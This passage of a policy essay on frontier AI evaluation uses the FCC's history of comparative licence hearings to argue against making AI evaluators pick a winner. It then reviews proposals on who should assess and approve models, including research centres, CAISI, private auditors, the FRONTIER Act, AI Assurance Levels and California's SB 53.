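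The method compares two unreleased models only indirectly, through the reference models, which adds random error. Developers would have to keep old versions of closed models available, unchanged, for as long as the evaluator needs them. When the evaluator replaces a reference model, it should test the old and new ones side by side for a while, so that earlier scores remain usable.

### When American regulators had to pick a winner

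For nearly fifty years, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose among rival applicants for radio and television licences. In March 1944, the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilohertz. Two months later, the Ashbacker Radio Corporation applied to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The two signals would have interfered. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's.

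In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the FCC had deprived Ashbacker of the hearing Congress promised applicants by first granting the frequency to Fetzer. A hearing after that grant could achieve little. If two genuine applications were mutually exclusive, the FCC had to consider both before granting either.

The FCC therefore held comparative hearings, which resembled trials and could be very slow. The contest for Channel 5 in Boston began in 1954. The FCC chose a newspaper's subsidiary in 1957, reopened the case after learning of private meetings between the newspaper's publisher and the FCC's chairman, and gave the channel to a rival in 1969. The rival went on air in 1972. FCC commissioner Richard Mack resigned in 1958 over a Miami case, after a congressional inquiry heard that he had taken money from a lawyer linked to the winning applicant.

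The criteria were also weak. A 1965 FCC policy statement favoured applicants whose owners would help run the station, so applicants designed their ownership to earn this preference. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), a federal appeals court struck down the preference. After 28 years, the FCC had no evidence that stations run by their owners served the public better, and a winner could abandon the arrangement soon after getting the licence.

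The FCC suspended the hearings in 1994. In 1996, Congress told the FCC to renew a station's licence on the station's own record, without asking whether a challenger might do better. That replaced a comparative assessment with a single-system one. In 1997, Congress required auctions for most new commercial licences.

The FCC had to choose between applicants for the same frequency, but an evaluation body can approve two rival frontier models or reject both. The FCC's experience is a reason not to require evaluation bodies to pick a winner, especially since AI safety criteria are hard to validate.

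Two situations could still make companies compete for approval. If a government limited the total risk from all models, the first company to win approval would use up part of the allowance. If an evaluation body could test only one model at a time, the company at the front of the queue could release first. In both cases, under the principle in *Ashbacker*, the body should consider everyone affected before it commits itself. Auctions would be a poor substitute, because the company willing to pay most may not have the safest model.

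### Who should assess, and who should decide?

Recent proposals differ on how far to separate the assessor from the developer, the government and the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The order's wording is less clear, since it says only that the director makes "such a determination", but the order does not require an outside check.

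The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The centres would assess the models, and government agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive early access.

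The Federation accepts that adding another assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. A stronger objection is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, and the public still couldn't see the classified results. They would also have to finish within the same 30 days unless developers granted more time.

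Sexton proposes a mandatory review that either CAISI or licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, could carry out. He acknowledges problems with both. Government agencies can take years to decide while new models appear within months, and a White House that controls release could abuse that power. Private auditors might be quicker and less political, but they would take payment from the companies they audit and would find it harder to use classified information.

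He wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year under either option, roughly seven to ten times its current budget, depending on the estimate. That is little compared with what the companies spend, and money alone won't give CAISI the authority to block a release.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether the model should go ahead. A dangerous model would reach the public by default if the auditor missed the danger or found it only moderately alarming.

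In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

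These levels would help with comparison, because two audits at the same level should involve similar access and effort. But readers could easily mistake a grade of the audit for a grade of the model. A thorough AAL-4 audit might find that a model is dangerous, while a brief AAL-1 audit of a more dangerous model finds nothing. The higher levels also require companies to give auditors much more access to their work, which they have little reason to do voluntarily if the audit could delay a release.

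California has started with disclosure instead. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues explain that under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in ineffective policies, and that disclosure gives lawmakers better evidence for later ones. Disclosure also costs companies less than a mandatory review and lets them try different methods.

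The same flexibility makes their results hard to compare, and a state that checks claims without approving releases may discover a problem only after the public has the model. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment capacity. It will have to recruit from a small field where people move easily between assessors and developers. One writer of their report has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Any new body therefore needs rules on when staff may move to a company whose models they have tested.
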